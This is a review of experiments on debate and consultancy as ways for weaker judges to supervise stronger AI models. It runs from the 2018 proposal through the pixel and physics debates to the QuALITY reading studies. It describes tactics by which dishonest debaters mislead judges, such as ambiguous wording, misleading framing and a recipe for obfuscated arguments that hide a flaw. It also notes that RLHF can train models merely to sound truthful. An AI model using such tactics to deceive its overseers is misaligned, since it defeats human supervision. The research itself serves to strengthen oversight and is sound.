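# Empirical studies of debate and consultancy with humans and language models

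## What a debate experiment tests and how it is set up

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people who check their work. Two debaters, usually copies of one AI model, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Since 2018, researchers have tested whether judges choose the correct answer and whether training a model on their verdicts makes it more truthful.

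Such a method is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. The ratings reflect the truth only as far as the raters can tell true from false. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that where they can't, RLHF trains a model merely to sound truthful. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time.

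### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the observation that some tasks are harder to supervise than others. People can do some tasks themselves, such as labelling pictures, and a machine can learn to imitate them. They can also judge some tasks they can't do, such as controlling a robot so that it does a backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticism may also be wrong and need criticism of its own. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches a point the judge can settle.

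"AI safety via debate" describes a game in which two agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might change sides at each step, but doesn't have to compare everything there is to know about the two places, because the debate follows a single line of dispute.

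Complexity theory, which studies how much computing problems need, suggests that short debates can settle large questions. In the theoretical model, a checking procedure H replaces the human judge, and its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. If a single agent supplies an answer x, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. An opponent who replies with y extends this to "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

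Counting primes is an example of how debate works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and the judge can only add and test whether a single number is prime. Bob says the total is wrong. Alice has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, Bob picks the half he disputes, and she splits that one again. After about thirty splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Bob cannot win if Alice's first total was right.

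Irving and colleagues offered the theory as an analogy, since human judges are not checking procedures. Their proposal rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hoped that, if this is true, both agents would do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and that a model could learn to do so through self-play, debating copies of itself much as programs have learned Go. The trained model would then answer questions without a debate. Whether the claim holds in a given setting has to be tested by experiment, and they left this to others apart from a small test with images of handwritten digits. They also gave reasons to doubt the claim, including that a judge may hold a false belief that no argument will change. Buhl and colleagues add that an argument may be obfuscated, meaning that it contains a flaw that neither debater can find with any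 feasible amount of computing.

### Better verdicts and more truthful models

Debate experiments address two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a debate helps a judge reach the right verdict. Experimenters can test this by having models or people argue, without training them first, and comparing the judge's verdicts with an answer key. The second is whether training a model to win debates makes its own answers more accurate. To test this, experimenters have to train a model and then check its answers.

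Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use an imaginary protocol to show how far apart the two can lie. Under "OpenTrust" a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time, so a perfectly credulous judge would have looked excellent. Yet such a judge would reward a lie exactly as much as the truth. The measure they prefer compares two situations, one in which an agent argues for the true answer and one in which it argues for the false answer:

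agent score difference = log(judge's probability for the true answer when the agent defends it) − log(judge's probability for the false answer when the agent defends that)

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero. In a debate where identical models speak simultaneously, the measure amounts to the judge's score, since the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored. Under other protocols, the measure and the judge's score can differ.

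Most of the evidence concerns the judge's accuracy rather than a model's truthfulness. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran nine kinds of task without training any debaters, and describe judge accuracy as a proxy for debate's usefulness in training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did train a model to win, but they also measured the judge's accuracy. They assigned each debater its side, so the model had no answer of its own to get right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a model according to a weaker judge's verdicts on its mathematical solutions, then counted how many of those solutions were correct.

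Julian Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that researchers had shown that supervisors can become more accurate, but had not yet reached their goal of training more accurate models. An accurate judge is not enough for that. According to Buhl and colleagues, training must also come close to the point where neither debater could gain by changing strategy, and the model must not prevent training from reinforcing winning strategies by avoiding them.

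### The protocols

In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. Most experimenters instead give one participant (the honest debater) the correct answer to defend and the other (the dishonest debater) an incorrect one. Irving and colleagues recommended this for experiments, partly because people may be inclined to tell the truth even when a lie would win. The table describes this assigned form of debate and the protocols that researchers compare it with.

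| Protocol | Who argues | Who chooses the side | What the judge has when deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two debaters, for opposing answers | The experimenter | Both cases, usually with replies to each other |
| Consultancy | One consultant | The experimenter; the side is correct half the time | One case, often with replies to the judge's questions |
| Open consultancy | One consultant | The consultant | One case, as in consultancy |
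| Double consultancy | Two consultants, for opposing answers | The experimenter | Both cases, with no rebuttal between them |
| Direct answering | Nobody | Nobody | The question and the possible answers |

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge hears from a single expert who cannot be trusted and who deliberately argues for something false on half the questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. However, ordinary models do not defend falsehoods half the time, which is one reason some researchers consider plain consultancy too easy to beat and prefer the open form. Arnesen and colleagues added double consultancy so that comparing it with debate would show how much rebuttal contributes beyond hearing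 both sides.

When a task does not come with two ready-made answers, one model acts as proposer and writes a solution, a second acts as critic, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic's instructions vary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer if it finds nothing wrong, so no participant has to defend a position it believes false.

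Direct answering provides a baseline, because a judge who scores 80% after a debate may have known 80% of the answers beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) address the same problem by asking each judge for an answer before the debate and again after it.

### Known answers and weaker judges

Debate is meant for questions whose answers no supervisor can check, so nobody could score a judge on them. Experimenters therefore use questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. This design is called sandwiching. The judge starts below expert level, and the experiment measures how close to expert level the protocol can bring the judge.

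The usual measure is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) run each consultancy question twice, once with the consultant arguing each side, and average the results. They also record a debater's win rate, which is how often the judge picks that debater's answer. Win rate can be measured without an answer key, so developers could train models on it when the correct answers are unknown. Experimenters use questions with known answers to check whether accuracy rises with win rate.

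Experimenters have made the judge weaker than the debaters in two ways. One is the hidden-passage setup, in which the debaters can read a text but the judge sees only what they quote from it. Irving and colleagues suggested something similar in 2018, when no available system could outthink a human judge on most tasks. They proposed replacing a debater that "thinks better" with one that "knows more". The judge has to be able to trust the quotations, because otherwise the debaters could argue indefinitely about what the text says. Khan and colleagues used software that compares each quotation with the text and marks it as verified or not. Michael and colleagues capped quotations at 250 characters per debater per turn, which on average exposes at most 1.8% of a story in each round.

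The alternative is a capability gap, where the debaters and the judge can see the same material but the judge is less able. Elasky and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro argue before Gemini 3 Flash about abstract grid puzzles. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue before weaker models and before people without expertise in the topic.

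Hiding a text from the judge guarantees a large gap in knowledge between debater and judge. But a debater who finds the right paragraph and shows it to the judge does something a search tool might also have done, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that part of the gain in these experiments comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving said that debaters have to be better than the judge along some dimension, which may be something other than knowledge when the task needs reasoning. A gap in capability is closer to what worries people about future systems, but it is harder to measure. Carro and colleagues rely on general benchmark rankings, which they call a limited measure. A judge who sees everything may also do about as well without any debate.

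### QuALITY

Most hidden-passage experiments take their texts from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test language models on long documents. It has 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. The question writers read each text in full and earned bonuses for questions that were difficult but fair.

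To identify those questions, Pang and colleagues used two groups of readers. Five timed readers saw each question and its options, then had 40 seconds with the text, enough to skim or search for a keyword, and 5 more seconds to choose. Another three or five readers had no time limit. A question stayed in the dataset only if a majority settled on one answer and a majority of the untimed readers found it answerable and unambiguous. It joined the hard subset of 3,360 questions if most of the timed readers got it wrong. Pang and colleagues also gave a sample of the dataset to new readers with no time limit. The majority answer of three readers was right for 89.1% of the hard questions, so even full access to the text does not guarantee a perfect score.

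The untimed readers also named the most tempting wrong option. Debate experimenters commonly pair that option with the correct answer, so guessing is right 50% of the time. They mostly use the science-fiction stories, because judges can't work out what happened in an obscure invented plot from general knowledge. This works fairly well. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each option a probability between 45% and 55%. Khan and colleagues found that without the story, models scored 48% and people scored 60%, so the wording of the options must sometimes give people a hint.

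### One question, seen from the judge's chair

In an invented story, a freighter captain sets out for a colony that has called for help but turns back halfway, and a judge must decide why. Answer A, which is correct, is that he realises the colonists faked the distress call. Answer B is that the ship is short of fuel. Early in the story, the engineer reports that the tanks are nearly empty, but she later finds a full reserve tank. Later still, the captain replays the call and hears somebody humming underneath the screams. A judge answering directly knows none of these details and might well pick fuel because it is the more ordinary reason.

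In a debate, the judge first receives two opening statements written independently. The honest debater quotes the line about the humming, and the dishonest debater quotes the engineer on the empty tanks. Both quotations are marked as genuine, so the judge has little basis for choosing between them. In the next round, the honest debater, having read the fuel argument, quotes the discovery of the reserve tank. The dishonest debater can call the humming static, but still has to explain why a captain with a full tank would turn back for fuel. In double consultancy, the judge would also have read about the humming and the empty tanks, but would have learned of the reserve tank only if the honest consultant had foreseen the fuel argument.

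Consultancy splits the question into two sessions. In one, the consultant defends fuel and quotes the engineer. The judge is careful and asks whether the ship takes on fuel later in the story. The consultant says no, which is true because the reserve tank was on board all along. The judge has no reason to ask about a tank or a recording. In the other session, the consultant defends the faked call and quotes the humming, and the fuel never comes up. Each time, the judge sees one confident consultant with one genuine quotation. A judge who believes the consultant both times is right once and wrong once, an accuracy of 50%.

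## OpenAI's first experiments, 2018 to 2020

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate while working at OpenAI. Language models in 2018 could not argue well enough to test the idea, so OpenAI's first experiments used computer players that uncovered pixels instead of speaking, and people who stood in for AI debaters in games that required language.

### The digit game

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits used to train programs to label each one from 0 to 9. Both debaters had access to the whole picture, but the judge, a small neural network, received only a few of its pixels.

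Irving and colleagues trained the judges before any debate began. They trained one judge to name a digit from six pixels chosen at random from the pen stroke, with the rest of the image hidden, and another to do so from four. With random pixels, the six-pixel judge was right 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, where guessing would give 10%. The judges were not trained further during the debates. That would have required the correct labels, which debate is meant to do without.

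One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each named its digit, then the two took turns uncovering one pixel of the pen stroke at a time until the judge could see four or six in all. The judge scored each digit, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. In an example Irving and colleagues published with the paper, the picture shows a 5, but the dishonest debater says it is a 6 and uncovers pixels along the bottom curve to support the claim. The honest debater answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink.

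The debaters had no training. Before each move, a search program tried 10,000 continuations, checked how the judge would score the end of each, and played the pixel it had selected most often during the search. The dishonest debater was therefore close to the best possible liar for that judge, and few human volunteers lie that well.

Irving and colleagues ran two versions of the game. In the main version, the dishonest debater has to commit to a digit before the first pixel is revealed. In the other, it doesn't commit to a digit, the judge picks from all ten, and the dishonest debater wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. It can therefore push the judge towards a 6, then switch to an 8 if the honest debater blocks that.

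| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, debate alone added 11.5 percentage points and commitment added another 25.5. With six pixels, debate and commitment each added about 15 points. These figures average over who moves first, which matters because the first mover cannot answer the last pixel. In the four-pixel game without commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when moving second and 51.0% when moving first.

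The last column is comparable with the others, even though its judge chooses between two digits instead of ten, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the picture as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. With random pixels, a digit that beats all nine rivals is also the judge's top choice out of ten. Commitment helps because the honest debater can choose its pixels to rebut one known lie. Irving and colleagues averaged three runs per lie to reduce noise from the search, but without the averaging the honest debater's score falls by only one or two points.

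The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could uncover only inked pixels. Under that rule, an honest debater could not rule out an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

The game tests little about argument, because the debaters offer no reasoning to attack or wording to twist. Every pixel is a genuine piece of the picture, so a debater can mislead only by choosing which pixels to show. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a mathematical version in which each debater truthfully reveals one feature of the world per round and the judge updates its beliefs correctly. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the true answer wins, because either debater alone can reveal everything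 relevant, but with fewer rounds this is no longer guaranteed. Kovařík and Carey left out lies about features because an opponent could expose them and the judge could check. In ordinary argument, a judge often can't check, and may draw the wrong conclusion from true facts. Kenton and colleagues used images again in 2024, with language models that argued in words.

### Cats, dogs and quantum computers

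OpenAI's next game used a photograph of a cat or a dog, and people played every part. The two debaters saw the photograph, while the judge saw a blank canvas on which the debaters could draw rectangles as they talked. Either debater could lie, but each could reveal one pixel of the photograph to the judge during the game.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest player draws a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. The dishonest player can't admit that it is a cat's eye, and says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that a blade of grass would also put green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits the dishonest player to further claims about the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and the honest player reveals it. One pixel each is enough for a long debate, because the judge can accept a player's claim about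 a pixel's colour if the opponent doesn't reveal that pixel to refute it.

Irving and colleagues reported that the honest player usually won, but they played informally and gave no counts. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, doubted that the result would carry over to AI. A judge could ask both players to spend 15 seconds naming details of the picture. The honest player would only have to describe it, while the liar would have to invent a consistent animal quickly, which is hard for humans but might not be for a trained model. OpenAI's players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, so the win rate depended partly on how strict they were.

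Irving and Askell also described a few debates about theoretical computer science, with experts as debaters and laypeople as judges. One debate was about whether two classes of computing problem, PP and BPP, are probably equal. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the dishonest debater, and the honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding.

For the next debate, OpenAI let the judge ask questions throughout. The topic was how quickly a quantum computer could solve boolean satisfiability, the task of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The dishonest expert described a fast method. The honest expert pressed for details of one step, then used the one sentence of Wikipedia that the rules allowed to show that the step broke the physical law that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one. Every judge picked the honest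 expert, including several who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell credited the judge's questions with fixing the earlier problem. But the topic had changed too, so the two debates can't show that the questions made the difference. Irving and Askell offered the second transcript as an example rather than real data. They also warned that the honest expert might win an experiment merely because nobody had practised lying.

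### Physics puzzles and changing rules

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began running regular debates between people. According to *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), the team wanted to find rules under which two competing experts would do best by being right, and then use similar rules to train AI.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for understanding more than calculation. One is about an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? It stays the same, because the floating cube already displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team looked for questions that clever judges often got wrong and that debaters could answer reliably from understanding the physics. They had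 trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain why. They also tried hidden texts with limited quotations, which later became the usual design, but preferred physics because it forced judges to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

The debaters were researchers and paid contractors who knew some physics. At first the team planned a controlled comparison in which debaters would exchange statements of up to 350 characters and many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare these workers' accuracy with that of two baseline groups of judges, one that had seen only the question and one that had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The single explanation closely resembles what later researchers called consultancy.

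Barnes and colleagues gave this plan up. The online workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The team also decided that beating a baseline was too low a bar and slow to measure, so they set a fixed target instead, which was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. From then on they ran debates, worked out how the dishonest side was winning, changed the rules and tried again.

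The dishonest debater often won by dodging questions. In one debate, the honest side asked what would happen if the ice in an iceberg varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question in return. Judges couldn't keep track of which objections had been answered, so the team replaced free conversation with structured rounds. Both debaters write two to four short claims at the same time, then attach objections to each other's claims. The next round covers only one disputed objection, so a debater can't steer away from a weak point. Whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

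Dishonest debaters also did well by framing the problem misleadingly. They divided it into claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer. Having both sides present their cases simultaneously helped, because the honest debater was no longer limited to attacking the opponent's framing. The team later let debaters dispute whether a set of claims supported the answer, as well as whether each claim was true.

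In the structured rounds, dishonest debaters could also exploit ambiguous words. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't cause a spill. Water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the dishonest one chose the meaning that made that step true. It was difficult to explain this switch to a judge in 250 characters.

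The team responded by adding cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the experimenters can save a copy of the debater at that point for the opponent to question later. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers that it meant the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, and if it answers that it meant ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If its answers are inconsistent, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Experimenters can't copy a person, so the human debaters approximated the rule by returning to the earlier round and replaying the debate whenever an answer was unexpected. In the theoretical model, where debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the set of problems debate can solve from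 PSPACE to the larger class NEXP.

By the end of 2020, another rule required debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose the next dispute. Barnes and Christiano (2020) explain in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* that when the chooser was picked at random, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from ever reaching something the judge understood. Barnes said in an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021) that under the new rule, an honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points a few times, reach the flaw and win the points back, while a dishonest debater who faces a sound argument loses points without finding a flaw.

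Another change stopped debaters from gaining by overconfidence. Suppose the right probability for some claim is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the probability closer to the outcome won, the dishonest debater would beat an honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano scored probabilities by a rule that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With a logarithmic score, for instance, the honest debater averages 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02, or about −0.10, while the dishonest debater averages a worse score of about −0.18.

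Nobody knows how much any of these rules helped, because neither of the two reports on the project gives judge accuracy before or after a change. The debaters were also gaining practice, and the judges changed. For one pool of online workers, the team introduced a test that admitted only people who got five out of five reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The project had no comparison group, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work. Without such a group, nobody can separate the effect of cross-examination from the effect of better judges, or tell whether a debate beat a single expert's explanation.

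The dishonest wins are still informative. The team wanted rules that would hold up against any strategy, so one strategy that reliably beats them shows that the rules fail. Honest wins are weaker evidence, because a better liar might have won. To find better liars, Barnes advertised in August 2020 for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play against trained honest debaters.

### Flaws that neither side can find

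By December 2020 the team had encountered a tactic, the obfuscated argument, that no rule change seemed to counter. Such an argument has a faulty step that neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

Barnes and colleagues found an example when Barnes argued both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She was sure that, ignoring friction, the water from both must travel equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure. It seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't identify the mistake. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but would have had to weigh two large arguments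 against each other. The rules were meant to spare judges who don't know the subject from doing that.

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe. Say the dishonest debater must defend F, which is false. The debater picks a related claim A that, as far as either side knows, has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the error is in claim 2, and if A is false, it is in claim 1. The honest debater doesn't know which to attack. The dishonest debater can defend each claim in the same way, using a new claim that is equally likely to be true or false, which gives four claims, one of them false. After k rounds of splitting there are 2^k claims and only one error. An honest debater who has to guess in each round finds the error with probability 1/2^k, which is less than one in a thousand after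 ten rounds.

In the physics debates, the intermediate claims sounded like things an honest expert would say. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct an argument from such claims for every physics question they had been studying.

Judges could not solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because the honest arguments were long too. When Barnes and Christiano laid out one honest case as a tree of claims and supporting claims, they had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree complete, and an error in any of a large number of them could have undermined the conclusion. Where the two sides differed at the ends of the branches, they differed little, at most 96% against nearly 100%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. The honest expert may have good reason to call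 the other side's argument suspicious, but that reason can be a feel for physics that comes from solving a lot of problems, which a layperson cannot check.

This also weakens the theoretical case for debate. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have realistic limits, judges can trust roughly the arguments that the debaters could have written out and checked in full. Debate might still help with arguments too long for a person to check unaided, but not with the enormous ones that the 2018 proposal was meant to handle.

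The evidence that obfuscated arguments work in practice is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of them and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. When a reader of the December report asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". A proper test would give outside physicists an unlabelled mixture of sound and obfuscated arguments and count how often they found the error. Better physicists might have found the flaws easily, but AI systems might also be much better than people at building such arguments. Barnes still thought the problem was real and that it made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

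## One-turn and two-turn debates that did not help readers

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) included the comparison group that OpenAI's physics debates had lacked. Its questions came from QuALITY, a dataset built by the same New York University research group. Reading a QuALITY story takes about 20 minutes, and the experiment tested whether written arguments could let a judge answer correctly without reading it. According to *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), the group hired people to write the arguments because language models still handled long texts badly.

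### One argument for each answer

Fourteen freelance writers, picked from 112 applicants, read the stories in full. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each could write up to 500 characters and attach up to three snippets from the story, but neither replied to the other.

The judges were 194 online workers who had passed a reading test. Judges could study the question and its two options without a time limit before starting a 90-second timer. Starting it revealed the entire story, both arguments and both sets of snippets, and clicking a snippet took the judge to its place in the story. After the 90 seconds, everything but the question and options disappeared, and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose. In one comparison condition, judges saw the story and snippets but no arguments, and in the other they saw only the story. Three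 judges answered each question in each condition.

One question is about what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. The correct answer is that Si doesn't expect people in a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes a line in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and presents it as a sign of indifference to prestige. The line might just as well mean that Si wanted more money, but nobody was assigned to point this out to the judge.

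Parrish and colleagues broke accuracy down by which of QuALITY's original readers had found the wrong option tempting. Guessing would give 50%.

| Who had found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed and untimed readers (about half the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
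| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points in every row. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points in every row, an average loss of two to three points over all the questions. With 1,472 questions in the released data and three verdicts per question in each condition, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about two points either way, and probably wider because each worker judged many questions. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from these arguments unlikely, but it doesn't establish that they did harm. Bowman called the result "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice.

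Judges also favored longer arguments, although correct and incorrect arguments did not differ in length. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer.

### Adding a counterargument

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because they were independent of each other. A debate may depend on each side pointing out flaws in the other's case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by hiring freelance writers to rebut the existing arguments instead of making a fresh case for the other answer.

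In one story, an alien ship has captured some people, and readers must choose what the ship is mainly concerned with. In both answers, it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, either to its masters (correct) or to bounty hunters (wrong). The honest debater counters that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The dishonest debater calls the case for the correct answer deceptive because it leaves out the masters' ill intent, and adds that the context suggests the masters are bounty hunters. The debate ends with each side accusing the other of misreading the story.

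The second study also used more careful judges. Parrish and colleagues hired 32 freelancers, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the story. They gave one verdict after reading the first arguments and another after the counterarguments. In the comparison condition they again saw snippets without arguments. Judges could also abstain, and at first the bonuses made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. Many judges still seemed overconfident, so Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold to 75%.

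| Abstain if less sure than | What the judge saw besides the story | Verdict | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Snippets | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| 60% | Snippets | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| 60% | Snippets and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| 60% | Snippets and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
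| 75% | Snippets | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| 75% | Snippets | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| 75% | Snippets and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| 75% | Snippets and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

The last column shows that the counterarguments made little difference. Under the 60% threshold, accuracy fell by 0.4 points between the first and second verdicts, whether or not the judge was reading arguments. Under the 75% threshold, it rose by just under a point in both conditions. The cause of these changes, perhaps a second look at the story, seems to have affected both groups equally.

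Arguments lowered judges' scores by about three points under the lower threshold and by almost nothing under the higher one. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the degrees of freedom that Parrish and colleagues report for a companion test imply that they analysed only 13 judges. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Still, the arguments did not produce even a small apparent gain over snippets in either study.

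A likely reason the counterarguments didn't help is that the dishonest side got one too, and used it nearly as well. On a ten-point scale for quality, the honest counterarguments averaged 7.9 and the dishonest ones 7.1. Nobody then had to defend a counterargument, so a judge who couldn't decide between two conflicting arguments now had four to weigh. The writers don't seem to have ignored their instructions. Parrish and colleagues checked four stories and found that 90% of the honest counterarguments and 85% of the dishonest ones clearly responded to the argument they were attacking.

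### Possible explanations

Time pressure doesn't explain the results well, even though 90 seconds is very little time for a 5,000-word story. Most judges in the first study answered before the timer ran out, and pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. In the second study, the limit was far longer than most judges needed. The best pilot judges had typically spent 73 seconds on the first arguments and 56 on the counterarguments. Hurrying may still have affected the results of the first study, where workers were paid by the task. Judges with arguments took a median of 57 seconds, only three more than judges with snippets alone, although the two arguments could total 1,000 characters. Many must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story to read them.

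Access to the story may have mattered more. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could learn so much by skimming the story that they paid little attention to the arguments. In a survey after the first study, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading. Judges who said they read the arguments did no better with them than judges who said they ignored them, whereas those who read the snippets did better. These results fit that explanation, but also a simpler one, that the arguments contained little of use beyond the quotations.

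Khan and colleagues later produced evidence for the simpler explanation. They hid the story from a GPT-4 Turbo judge and compared debates containing only quotations with debates that also contained arguments. Even with no story to skim, the judge did better with quotations alone, because the arguments gave dishonest debaters more room to mislead. The judge was a model, though, and people may get more out of the arguments.

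Neither of the 2022 studies let judges ask questions. When Michael and colleagues piloted debates without questions, judges sometimes had basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and debaters ended up repeating the same points. But Khan and colleagues found that human judges were exactly as accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Their debates lasted three rounds, so a confusion had more chance of being cleared up without questions than in a single exchange. Their result shows that debates can help human judges who can't ask questions.

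Two turns may be too few. Commenting on Bowman's post, Paul Christiano strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions, though they might have to become complicated. Later experiments with model judges give little evidence that more turns help by themselves. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for one-turn and two-turn debates and found judges equally accurate on both. On code, logic and mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports that a critic's opening statement alone was as useful to the judge as a debate with rebuttals. A weak model may follow a long argument worse than a person does, so these results don't show whether more turns would help human judges. The number of turns may also matter less than whether the debaters know when the debate will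 end. Michael and colleagues' human debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, but the judge could always ask for another. A debater who lied therefore risked having to defend the lie, while the writers in the 2022 studies never had to defend anything.

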